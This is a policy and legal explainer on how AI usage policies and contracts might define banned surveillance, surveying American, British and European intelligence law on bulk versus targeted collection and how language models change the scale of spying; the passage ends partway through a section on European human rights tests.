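# Defining prohibited surveillance in AI usage policies: laws, contracts and enforcement

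## What a ban on surveillance has to define

A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, is the set of rules a company publishes for what customers may do with its AI models. AI companies generally forbid surveillance in these policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also negotiated over similar bans in contracts with the American military. The bans use words such as "mass", "domestic" and "monitoring", and people disagree about what those words cover. Benjamin Wittes (2026) points out in *The Situation* that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American law. Wittes, who edits the national security law publication Lawfare, was writing in support of a company that had set such a limit.

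Suppose a customer asks a model to find every person in the city who attended Saturday's protest and list their employers. Most people would call that surveillance, but the request could come from a detective looking for witnesses to a stabbing, a security ministry drawing up a blacklist, or a sociologist with a consent form from every marcher. If a company forbids "surveillance" without defining it, its reviewers have no way to tell these customers apart. Whoever drafts the ban has to settle six questions.

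1. *Whom is the customer watching?* Some rules protect everyone inside a country and others only its citizens. American surveillance statutes centre on the "U.S. person", broadly a citizen or lawful permanent resident, so a student on a visa can march beside her classmates and lack the protection they have.
2. *Who is doing the watching?* A rule written for the military leaves the city police free to make the same request, and the marchers' landlords too.
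3. *What data does the search draw on?* The marchers' own public posts could yield the list. So could intercepted messages, or phone locations that an agency bought from a data broker.
4. *Which act counts?* Somebody photographs the crowd, stores the pictures and later searches them. A model then matches faces or names to employers, and somebody telephones the employers. A ban on collecting covers only the start of that chain, and a language model usually comes in near the end.
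5. *How many people does it affect?* A march may have forty people in it or forty thousand. A drafter who writes "mass" has to decide whether forty is enough.
6. *What purpose or authorisation excuses it?* A warrant is the obvious excuse, but there are others. Wittes gives the example of cameras at the Pentagon that film everyone who walks up to the door and match their faces against images of known terrorists. He calls this mass surveillance, and perfectly legal.

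Senator Elissa Slotkin answered most of these questions in two sentences of the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which she introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The bill would bar the Department of Defense, which the U.S. government now calls the Department of War, from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals or groups inside the country without "an individualized, articulable legal basis". The rule would apply wherever the data came from and whether or not the people were citizens, and using AI to monitor even one person without such a basis would break it.

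A Pentagon analyst who made the protest request would therefore need a legal reason for each marcher. He would also face the bill's second sentence, which bars using AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The bill would not stop city police from making the same request. Its verbs also do not include buying or storing. A lawyer could argue that one search on one afternoon is not "monitoring", though "profiling" probably covers a list of people's employers. Slotkin expected her text to go into the 2027 defence policy bill, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

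### The vocabulary

Most of the terms in these arguments come from signals intelligence, the interception of communications. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) gives working definitions.

Collection means acquiring data and keeping it. A doorbell camera collects data if it saves its clips, but not if it only shows a live picture. The committee used the same definition, under which an agency collects a phone record when it stores the record on a government-controlled system. Scanning passing traffic with a filter that discards it within minutes or hours does not count as collection.

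A query is a search of data that somebody has already collected, such as looking for a friend's messages in an old inbox. The selector is the identifier used in the search, here the friend's email address. The committee noted that "selector" usually means a specific identifier but sometimes means any search term.

Metadata is information about a communication other than its contents, such as the numbers, times and call lengths on a phone bill. It can be revealing on its own. For example, the committee printed an invented call log in which one late-evening call went to a number that the directory lists as a pizza shop, so the call was probably a pizza order.

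Incidental collection gathers information about people who are not targets but are in contact with one. For example, a tap on a suspect's phone also records his mother when she calls him.

The committee noted that agencies do not use these words consistently. Under its own definition, call records that a phone company keeps for the government to search are not "collected" until the results reach a government computer. David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, took a different view in 2016. He considered a power to keep and search large quantities of data a bulk power whether the state or a private company held the data. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reproduces his comments.

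American officials have sometimes moved further from ordinary speech. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, describes a government usage in which agencies "gather" data when they build a database and "collect" it only when they query the database. The post says this is how a Director of National Intelligence could answer "no" under oath when asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans.

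For several years, NSA analysts searched a database of domestic phone records without the authority they needed. The National Research Council traced the error to the word "archive", which the agency and the court that supervised it had defined differently.

### Three tests for "mass"

People who try to separate mass surveillance from targeted surveillance generally use one of three tests, or a mixture of them.

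The number test counts the people or communications involved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, relies on it when it calls surveillance under Section 702 "mass surveillance". Under this American statute, agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from internet and phone companies. EFF cites a finding by government investigators that the agencies kept well over 250 million internet communications a year.

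The suspicion test depends on why each person is watched, not on how many people are. FRA's report uses the simplest version, in which targeted surveillance presupposes prior suspicion of an individual or organisation and untargeted surveillance starts without any. Privacy International's *Mass surveillance*, a campaign group's explainer, combines the two tests. Its definition covers data on "indefinite or large numbers of people" when the surveillance is not limited to those under reasonable suspicion.

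The selector test counts a search as targeted if it starts from particular phone numbers or email addresses, however many there are. Wittes applies this test when he describes Section 702 as "targeted surveillance, though vast in scale". He and EFF could agree on every fact about the programme and still classify it differently.

The selector test is also the easiest to satisfy without protecting anybody. If an agency collects the record of every call to a national bank's customer helpline, it has used one selector, a telephone number, to obtain records on perhaps a million people. This is targeted surveillance by the selector test but mass surveillance by the number test. It is also mass surveillance by the suspicion test, because even if the agency has good grounds to suspect a fraudster in the call centre, it has none to suspect the callers.

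The problem is worse if "selector" can mean any search term. "Every phone in the main square between two and four on Saturday" is then a selector, and the protest request counts as targeted surveillance of a place.

The number of people watched and the grounds for suspecting them are separate criteria. A police force that obtains a separate warrant for each of 20,000 gang members is watching many people, but it has grounds to suspect each one. An officer who reads the messages of a twelve-person book club because he dislikes its reading list has no such grounds, yet a rule against "mass" surveillance would not cover him if "mass" refers only to the number of people watched.

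The National Research Council's committee tried to fix the selector test by defining bulk collection as collection in which a significant portion of the stored data concerns identifiers that are not targets at the time. The amount of data alone does not decide the question. Saving all email to and from one arrested terrorist's address counts as targeted. A filter for every call from France to Yemen may let through so many irrelevant people that the collection no longer counts as targeted. The definition handles the helpline well, but the committee conceded that no precise threshold separates the two categories, so a drafter who adopts it still has to decide how large a portion is significant.

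### What language models change

Watching a large population used to take a large staff. During the Vietnam War, the U.S. Army's CONUS Intel programme used about 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). At that rate of roughly 67 files per agent, keeping files on the present population of some 340 million would take about five million agents.

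In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance through metadata from spying, by which he means listening to what people say. Long before language models arrived, computers could analyse metadata without a person having to make sense of it. In his examples, software can list all the red sedans that used a road last month, or find pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, a sign of a secret meeting. Spying stayed small because somebody had to make sense of the conversations. Schneier argues that language models remove this limit, since they can summarise conversations and sort millions of them by topic.

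A rough calculation shows the size of the change. If a million residents each send forty messages a day, and a reader needs ten seconds for each, reading them all takes about 14,000 people working eight-hour days. Keyword search only partly solved this problem, and did so poorly. Astral Codex Ten notes that a dissident can defeat a search for his name by not writing it.

The contributors' example of what becomes possible is a "presumed loyalty" score for every citizen. An agency might buy a year of messages from a company. Its software would give each person's messages to a model, with an instruction to note every remark about the government, including jokes and allusions, and return a number from 0 to 100. The software would then sort the list by score, and an analyst would read the thousand names at the bottom. The contributors believe this would be a lawful use of AI in the United States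 today if the agency bought the data. As they describe the rules, an agency may run only targeted queries on messages it intercepted incidentally.

The agency in this example intercepts nothing and enters no names. It starts without suspecting anyone and uses the search to identify suspects.

Earlier analysis software could not do this because it mostly linked records that shared an identifier, such as a telephone number that appeared in two databases. According to Just Security, researchers have since used language models to match pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles from the substance and style of the writing. An analyst can also start with a trait, for example by asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement. The customer with the protest request would therefore not need an attendance list if it had access to the city's messages.

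A model that scored 1% of residents wrongly would put 10,000 wrong entries into the file of a city of a million. Analysts may well trust those entries, because they can expect more blame for ignoring a real warning than for following up a false one.

It is hard to establish how far agencies already work this way. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation from late 2026, found that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can likely analyse sentiment and map relationships. These findings are tentative because, according to the group, nearly all of this happens in secret.

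Commentators disagree about which acts a ban should count as surveillance. Wittes would limit "surveillance" in an AI company's ban to the covert acquisition of data. He worries that a ban on analysis would also cover studies of vaccination patterns, or a military planner's dataset of where Americans live in an area the military is thinking of bombing. But his definition would allow the loyalty score, so long as the agency obtained the messages in a way that was not itself forbidden. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* argues instead that what matters is the collection and analysis of vast quantities of Americans' information, however the government obtained it.

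Wittes's examples are good, but they seem to call for defining purpose more carefully rather than leaving analysis out of the ban. A loyalty score's only function is to single out individuals, which neither the vaccination study nor the planner's map has to do. A drafter could forbid analysis that produces judgments about identifiable people without a legal basis for each, which is close to what Slotkin's bill does, and still allow the epidemiologists' work.

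### Where a company's rules sit

A company can set out its definitions in its public usage policy, which covers customers in general. It can also negotiate a contract with a single customer, usually a large one. The contract may tighten or relax the public rules, and outsiders seldom see its full text. The technical part, the safety stack, consists of the refusals a company trains into its model, the classifiers that sort requests into permitted and prohibited, and the logs that its staff can review.

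Governments and companies fight over the contract in particular, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did in early 2026 when the Pentagon asked for a model it could use for any lawful purpose. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told Axios for *AI's mass surveillance problem* that neither the Pentagon nor a company was a particularly good place for a democracy to leave such decisions. Others trust technical safeguards less than legal ones. EFF, writing about OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, argued that technical assurances have never been enough to rein in surveillance agencies.

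Each layer can answer only some of the six questions. A classifier screening the protest request receives its wording and perhaps a file of names. It cannot check whether the customer holds a warrant, and unless the company has recorded who the customer is, it cannot distinguish the detective from the ministry. A contract can settle both points in advance by naming the customer and requiring it to state a legal basis before it runs the search.

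## Bulk and targeted collection in American and British intelligence law

If a contract requires an American intelligence agency to state its legal basis for surveillance, the agency will cite from a handful of laws and orders, some of which OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon names. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs most interception for intelligence purposes inside the United States. It created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose eleven judges consider the government's applications in secret and usually hear only the government's side. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most interception abroad, and no court approves that work in advance. Defense Department rules set out how the military's agencies, including the NSA, must carry out the order.

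Officials have described nearly every programme under FISA as targeted, but some collected records on millions of people whom no agency had chosen as a target, because a few ordinary words have particular meanings in the law.

### What counts as "electronic surveillance"

Under FISA's ordinary procedure, an agency that wants to conduct electronic surveillance must show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone line, account or place in question. The court sometimes rejects applications, as it did in January 2025 when the FBI had not shown probable cause for each facility it wanted to monitor, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. ODNI estimates that individual orders based on probable cause covered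 606 targets in 2025, including 49 U.S. persons.

The procedure applies only to what the law counts as electronic surveillance. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* covers four activities:

- acquiring the contents of a wire or radio communication by intentionally targeting a particular, known U.S. person who is in the country
- acquiring, on American soil, the contents of a wire communication to or from anyone in the United States, when no party to it has consented
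- intentionally acquiring the contents of a radio communication whose sender and intended recipients are all in the United States
- using a device in the United States to monitor something other than a wire or radio communication, such as a conversation in a bedroom

For every activity on this list except the second, the definition also requires that people would reasonably expect privacy and that the police would need a warrant.

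Whether the NSA is conducting "electronic surveillance" under FISA can depend on where and how it intercepts a call, even when the effect on the caller's privacy is the same. Suppose an American in Chicago phones her brother in Lyon. If the NSA taps the cable in New Jersey, it is conducting electronic surveillance and needs authority under FISA. If it taps the same cable on the French side, it is not, unless it is targeting that particular woman's calls. If the call travels by satellite, the agency could pick it up from an antenna in West Virginia without meeting the definition, because one of the speakers is abroad.

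All four activities involve acquiring information, so an analyst who searches a database that the agency already holds, or asks a model to summarise it, is not conducting electronic surveillance. Nor is an analyst who reads public posts, since nobody expects those to be private. The usual reading also excludes records that an agency buys. The protest request from the opening example could fall wholly outside the definition if the agency photographed the march from the pavement, matched the faces to public profiles and listed the employers. A company that bans "surveillance" prohibits very little of this if it lets a lawyer read the word as FISA defines it.

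The definition of a U.S. person also varies between texts. FISA includes citizens, lawful permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. Executive Order 12333 counts a foreigner as a U.S. person only if the agency knows that he is a permanent resident. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, can protect people who are not U.S. persons under either text. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court tied its protection to people who have developed a sufficient connection with the country, which can include a student on a visa. FISA also protects such a student in one respect, because its rule on wire communications covers any person in the United States.

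### "Relevant" and the phone records of millions

FISA treats records that a company already holds separately from intercepted messages. Section 215 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask the court for an order to produce "any tangible things". The consolidated *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (2025) requires the application to include a statement of facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the things are relevant to an authorised investigation. An investigation of a U.S. person could not rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, and Senator Slotkin's bill on military AI repeats this limit.

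Starting in 2006, the court used this provision to order certain telephone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records, every day. The records showed which number called which, when and for how long. In June 2013 *The Guardian* published one of the orders, to Verizon, after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked it.

Judge Claire Eagan explained the court's reasoning in an opinion two months later. Known and unknown terrorists use telephones, and the NSA finds the unknown ones by starting with a suspicious number and tracing its contacts. Because the agency cannot tell beforehand which records it will need, the court considered the whole set relevant to the investigations. A detective could use the same argument to demand every letter the post office carries, since the one he needs is probably among them.

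The court limited the searches instead. Analysts could search on a number only if they had a reasonable, articulable suspicion that it belonged to a terrorist group. They could then go three steps out, to its contacts, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, gave an example in its January 2014 report. If every number has 75 new contacts, one search reaches 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers. The NSA searched on around 300 numbers in 2012, which at the same rate would reach more than 120 million. Each search was targeted in the sense that it began with one suspicious number.

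Three of the board's five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. They wrote that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA received them, and that "relevant" no longer sets a limit if it is read to cover everything. The other two members considered the government's reading reasonable and pointed out that many federal judges had accepted it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed with the majority in *ACLU v. Clapper*.

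Congress responded the next month with the USA FREEDOM Act, which, according to the House Judiciary Committee (2015), "prohibits bulk collection of records under Section 215". The Act kept the word "relevant" but also required every application to include a "specific selection term". The U.S. Code defines this as a term that specifically identifies a person, account, address or personal device, or another specific identifier. The term must also narrow the request as far as is reasonably practicable. Congress listed terms that normally fail, including the name of a phone company, a city, a zip code and an area code.

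This is a considerable improvement on the bare selector test. A request for "every phone in Denver" now fails outright. The number of a bank's customer helpline identifies something specific, but the government would also have to show that no narrower request would serve. A football stadium is a harder case between these two, because it has an address and "address" is on the permitted list.

The new law also let the government obtain call records from the companies as they were created, if it had a reasonable suspicion about a particular person, account or device. The companies supplied the target's records and then those of the target's contacts. ODNI reported in 2019 that 11 targets yielded about 434 million call records in 2018, covering some 19 million phone numbers. The record count includes duplicates, since two companies may report the same call, but each phone number is counted once.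 The NSA stopped using this power in August 2019 and deleted the records, and the power expired in March 2020.

The rest of Section 215 expired on the same day for new investigations. In those investigations, the FBI can now obtain records only from transport companies, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental firms. It can still use the broader version in investigations that began earlier. In the table, "identifiers" means the phone numbers and email addresses of targets and the people in contact with them.

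| Power | Year | Targets | Data collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call records under the USA FREEDOM Act | 2018 | 11 | about 19 million phone numbers |
| Business records | 2025 | 3 | 268,369 identifiers |
| Tracing of incoming and outgoing calls or messages | 2025 | 1 | 19,484 identifiers |

ODNI states that the two powers still in use do not permit bulk collection, which is correct under the statutory definition because each order starts from a specific term. But the tracing order, which had a single target, collected the identifiers of more than 19,000 others.

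### Who is a "target" under Section 702

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, removes the need for a separate court order for each person. Every year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the categories of intelligence to be collected, and the court reviews those categories and the agencies' procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* says the court authorises this surveillance programmatically rather than individually. The certified categories have been foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking.

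Agencies choose the targets themselves. A target must be a non-U.S. person whom the agency reasonably believes to be outside the United States, and the agency must expect to get foreign intelligence. The agency then orders an American provider to hand over the communications of a selector the target uses, such as an email address. Analysts must record the facts behind each choice, and Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's decisions afterwards.

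The government need not suspect a target of wrongdoing. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to American foreign affairs, so a Brazilian trade official whose emails would help American negotiators can be a target. A target can also be a group or a company. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. It counts each selector as a separate target unless it knows one target uses several, which may inflate the estimate.

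Nobody has published a count of the people, some of them Americans, who exchange messages with targets. If each target exchanged messages with 100 people and no two targets had a contact in common, the collection would include about 35 million correspondents. The law forbids "reverse targeting", which means targeting a foreigner to reach a particular American in the United States. Agencies may keep messages from Americans that they collect incidentally, under rules that limit storage and circulation. In 2023 the Oversight Board warned against taking "incidental" to mean rare or unimportant.

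For some years the NSA's targeted collection also included messages that merely mentioned a target's email address, even when neither the sender nor the recipient was a target. In 2011 the court found that the agency's methods for tapping internet cables collected tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. The NSA stopped collecting messages "about" a target in 2017, and in 2024 Congress removed its option to resume.

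Most of the argument today is about what agencies do with messages after collecting them. Agencies may search the stored messages using an American's name, phone number or email address if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. ODNI says these queries are a basic step that gathers no new data and can protect people, for example by identifying the victims of a foreign cyberattack. EFF and other critics object that the government is reading an American's private messages without ever showing a judge a reason to do so.

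The FBI's record gave the critics examples to cite. In an opinion that the government published in 2023, the court described searches on 133 people whom police had arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020. In another case, an analyst ran a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The collection targeted foreigners abroad, but the FBI searched it for information about Americans at home.

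Congress tightened the FBI's rules in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Agents now need a written justification and the approval of a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, and they may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, according to the news round-up *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). ODNI reported 5,518 for the year to November 2024 and 7,413 for the year after. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724 terms associated with Americans to search the contents of communications in 2025.

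The FBI counts each distinct term once in these figures, however often agents search for it, so the number of searches is higher. But if one term in a batch of fifty concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty. The bureau receives the communications of only about 3% of Section 702 targets. The fall since 2022 is too large for counting rules to explain, which suggests that internal controls did reduce the number of searches. These controls still leave the FBI to decide whether to search, and Americans seldom get a chance to contest its decision. Prosecutors must notify defendants before using FISA information against them, but none of the notices they gave from 2023 to 2025 concerned Section 702.

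### Congress lets Section 702 lapse

The 2024 act extended Section 702 for only two years, to April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026), President Trump asked for another 18 months, citing the military operations in Iran, but House Republicans could not agree. A group of lawmakers from both parties insisted on a warrant requirement for FBI searches. After an overnight standoff, Congress passed a ten-day extension. In *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) welcomed it on EFF's behalf as more time to fight for reform.

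A further postponement moved the deadline to 12 June. By then Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to extend the power under him, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The House voted down an extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

Collection continued anyway, because the court had approved new certifications in March 2026 and the law's transition rules keep an existing approval valid until it expires. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that agencies collecting from American providers would then generally need an individual order for each target,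 based on probable cause. Either the court, which now handles about 600 targets a year, would have to take on hundreds of thousands, or the agencies would have to drop most of them. Many targets could not meet the standard. A Brazilian trade official, for example, may be of interest without being an agent in the sense FISA requires.

In November, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the CIA and the Justice Department urged Congress to restore FISA Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The government says Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). Officials argue that a warrant requirement would slow intelligence work at a time of threats from China and Iran (Defense One, 2026).

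Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. EFF and more than 25 other groups wrote to oppose this. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the bill. The reformers' warrant rule would protect only U.S. persons, so agencies could still search foreigners' messages without a warrant.

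### "Bulk" in the executive orders

Most of the NSA's interception abroad falls outside FISA and under Executive Order 12333, which authorises the agencies to collect foreign intelligence. The order requires the Attorney General to approve their procedures for information about U.S. persons, and requires the agencies to use the least intrusive techniques feasible when they collect in the United States or against U.S. persons abroad. It does not forbid bulk collection. In 2014 *The Washington Post* reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had built a system able to record every telephone call in a foreign country, which would include calls from Americans, and keep the recordings for a month.

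In February 2022 Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich disclosed that the CIA ran its own bulk collection programme under Executive Order 12333, outside the FISA system. Oversight Board staff had found that analysts who searched this data for information about Americans did not have to record why.

President Biden's Executive Order 14086, of October 2022, defines bulk collection as collecting large quantities of signals intelligence "without the use of discriminants", such as specific identifiers or selection terms. The number of people affected therefore does not determine whether collection is bulk. The order does not specify how narrow a discriminant must be, so an agency could argue that even a filter for calls from France to Yemen, the National Research Council's example, makes collection targeted.

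The order limits the purposes of surveillance, which FISA mostly does not. Agencies may collect in bulk only when targeted collection cannot reasonably obtain what they need. They may use bulk data for six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks, and the president can add others in secret. Agencies may not collect any signals intelligence, bulk or targeted, to suppress dissent. This ban protects foreigners as well as Americans, so it would clearly bar an American agency from using intercepts to compile a foreign ministry's blacklist of marchers. The order also lets people in certain countries complain to a review court.

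A later president can revoke any of this without Congress's approval. In September 2025 the Oversight Board reported that the agencies had updated their policies as the order required. By then Trump had dismissed three of the board's four members.

### When the Defense Department has "collected" something

The military's rules on information about U.S. persons begin with collection, so the definition of "collected" determines when they take effect. Under the Defense Department's 1982 regulation, 5240.1-R, information counted as collected only when an employee of an intelligence component received it for use in the course of official duties. Data acquired electronically counted only once somebody had "processed" it "into intelligible form", so an agency could store unprocessed recordings without having "collected" them. The NSA's signals intelligence manual defined collection differently,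 as selecting particular communications for further processing.

Under the manual that replaced the regulation in 2016, 5240.01, collection has its ordinary meaning, so information is collected when a component receives it, whether or not the component keeps it. The manual makes exceptions for data that passes only momentarily through a computer system and for internet material that an employee views without copying, saving or using it. When a component collects information about Americans on purpose, it generally has up to five years from collection to decide whether it may keep the information permanently. If the volume or sensitivity of the information about Americans raises special concerns, a senior official has to consider whether to authorise the collection.

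The difference matters more when software reads the intercepted material. Suppose an agency records a million phone calls, a speech model transcribes them all, and another program scores the transcripts, deletes all but forty and sends those to an analyst. Under the 1982 regulation, how many calls the agency has collected depends on which sentence a lawyer relies on. The transcription put a million calls into intelligible form, but an employee received only forty for use. The drafters assumed that somebody who made a recording intelligible would then listen to it, which is no longer true.

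Under the 2016 manual, the agency collected a million calls when they arrived, however much of the processing was automated. The manual's weak point is its exception for data that passes through a system only momentarily. A model could analyse a live stream and record the names of people who criticised the government without storing the messages. The agency would certainly have collected the names, but could argue that it never collected the messages. The drafters had little reason in 2016 to ask whether "momentarily" covers a stay long enough for a model to analyse the text.

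Once an agency has the data, the manual requires queries to be relevant to the agency's mission and as narrow as practicable. The rules for counting searches under Section 702 are written for analysts who look for an American by typing an identifier, such as a name, number or address. An instruction to a model to find everybody in the database who sounds angry about immigration raids contains no identifier. It should fail the requirement that a search be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. But if an agency ran it anyway, it might add nothing to the official count of searches on Americans, however many Americans the model returned.

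### Britain's bulk warrants

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives Britain's three intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA) four powers explicitly labelled "bulk". The agencies can intercept communications in bulk, obtain telecoms companies' records of who contacted whom, interfere with computers and phones on a large scale, and hold bulk personal datasets. Each power normally requires a warrant issued by a government minister and approved by a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. Police forces cannot apply for these warrants.

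Under the act, the main purpose of a bulk interception warrant must be to intercept communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive, so an email from Leeds to Madrid qualifies. An analyst who wants to select messages to read by searching for somebody known to be in Britain needs a further warrant aimed at that person. American reformers have tried and failed to get roughly the same rule for Section 702. The British rule depends on location rather than citizenship, so a foreign student in Leeds has the same protection as a British citizen there. It does not apply to metadata, which the agencies can search under the original warrant.

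Britain's power to acquire communications records extends to purely domestic calls, so British law explicitly permits something close to the American phone-records programme that ended in 2015. A judge now considers whether the acquisition is necessary and proportionate, and the government does not have to argue that every call in the country is relevant to an investigation.

The act uses the suspicion test to define a bulk personal dataset as a set of information about a number of people, most of whom are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the agency. Passport registers and electoral rolls meet this definition. The list of marchers' employers from the protest request would also meet it, whether 40 or 40,000 people marched, if an intelligence agency kept the list for analysis and had no interest in most of the marchers.

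In 2024 Parliament loosened this part of the act with the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act, which created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. Officials consider factors such as whether the people concerned made the data public, how widely known it is, and whether it has already been used in public. Once a judicial commissioner approves a category of such datasets, the agency can add to it without going back to the commissioner. The amendment also extended ordinary warrants for bulk datasets from six months to twelve. David Anderson, who reviewed the proposals in 2023, reported that the agencies wanted easier access to public data partly to train machine-learning tools.

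The change weakens the protection for the marchers. A photograph posted for friends and a tagged picture on a newspaper's website are both public, and an agency could argue that a collection of a hundred thousand such pictures carries a low expectation of privacy. The test is applied to the data as it was published, but the harm in the protest example comes from combining it. The 2024 act closed a different gap by requiring a warrant when an agency examines a bulk dataset that stays with a third party, such as a company.

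### The case for bulk access and the objections to it

The fullest public defence of these powers is Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, which he wrote for the British government in August 2016 while Parliament was considering the act. He and three security-cleared colleagues examined about 60 case studies and questioned agency staff. Anderson found a proven operational case for bulk interception, bulk acquisition of communications records and bulk personal datasets. He found that the case for bulk interference with equipment was distinct but not yet proven, because the agencies had not used that power.

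Anderson judged bulk collection against the alternatives. An agency that learns of a plot may know only a nickname and a city. With bulk data, it can look for a phone that matches and see whom that phone was in touch with last month. Without it, officers might have to recruit an informer, follow several innocent people, or wait. Anderson concluded that other methods were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive, and sometimes did not exist. Almost half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on bulk interception. The National Research Council's committee had reached a compatible view in 2015, that no software technique could fully replace bulk collection for questions about the past, because an agency cannot go back and target someone it had not heard of at the time.

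The Oversight Board applied a stricter test to the American phone-records programme, asking whether it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of any investigation of a threat to the United States. The board could not identify one instance. This conflicts with Anderson's finding less than it appears to, because the two reviews asked different questions about different powers. Anderson examined several powers aimed largely at foreign communications and asked whether they helped, and whether anything else would have done as well. The board examined one database of domestic call records, which duplicated much of what the FBI could get with ordinary legal orders. When the same board studied Section 702 in 2014, it judged the programme valuable and found that over a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from it. It objected to the unknown number of Americans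 in the data and to the searches on them, which it said pushed the programme close to being unconstitutional.

Some of the evidence for these powers is less careful than Anderson's. In arguing for renewal, the House Intelligence Committee (2023) noted that there had not been another 9/11 since Section 702 began. This is weak evidence that the program prevented one, because there was also none in the seven years between the attacks and the start of Section 702.

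By 2023 a majority of the board wanted a court to approve individual searches on Americans under Section 702, though two members disagreed. The majority had found little evidence that the FBI's searches of this kind were valuable, apart from those that helped to protect victims. According to ODNI, an estimated 786 of the terms the FBI used to search for Americans in 2025 served mainly to protect the person concerned, while 3,934 related to a target or subject of an FBI investigation. A warrant rule could exempt the protective searches, and for the investigative ones an agent might often be able to show a judge some grounds for suspicion.

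British oversight bodies have criticized the breadth of the powers and the agencies' handling of data. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which had access to secret evidence, recommended in February 2016 that the government drop bulk equipment interference and warrants covering whole classes of datasets. The government kept both. In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, ruled that they had held bulk datasets and communications records unlawfully for more than a decade, until the government admitted the practice in 2015. In January 2023 the tribunal found that MI5 had for years broken the rules on storing and deleting intercepted material. It also found that senior people had known of the problem and that ministers had kept approving MI5's warrants without making adequate enquiries.

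## Mass surveillance in European human rights law

People who believe a European state has spied on them unlawfully can take their complaint beyond that state's own courts. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries that include Britain and Turkey. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law. Both courts have ruled on states' surveillance of people they do not suspect of anything. The human rights court lets intelligence agencies intercept communications in bulk if the law provides enough safeguards. By contrast, the Court of Justice prohibits states from making phone and internet companies store everybody's records, with exceptions for particular purposes.

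### The tests under Article 8

Article 8 of the Convention protects the right to respect for private and family life, the home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights explained in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that an authority interferes with this right by storing data about a person's private life, whatever it does with the data afterwards. This includes files on what particular people do in public, such as joining demonstrations. An analyst who saves a marcher's public posts in a file under the marcher's name therefore interferes with this right, although the same act falls outside FISA's definition of electronic surveillance. A camera that shows a live picture without recording it normally does not interfere with the right.

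The state can justify an interference if it passes three tests:

- *Legality.* The measure has a basis in domestic law, which people can consult and which explains clearly enough when the authorities may use it. The law need not let suspects predict when the police will tap their phones.
- *Legitimate aim.* The measure pursues an aim that Article 8 lists, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime.
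- *Necessity in a democratic society.* The measure answers a "pressing social need" and is proportionate to its aim.

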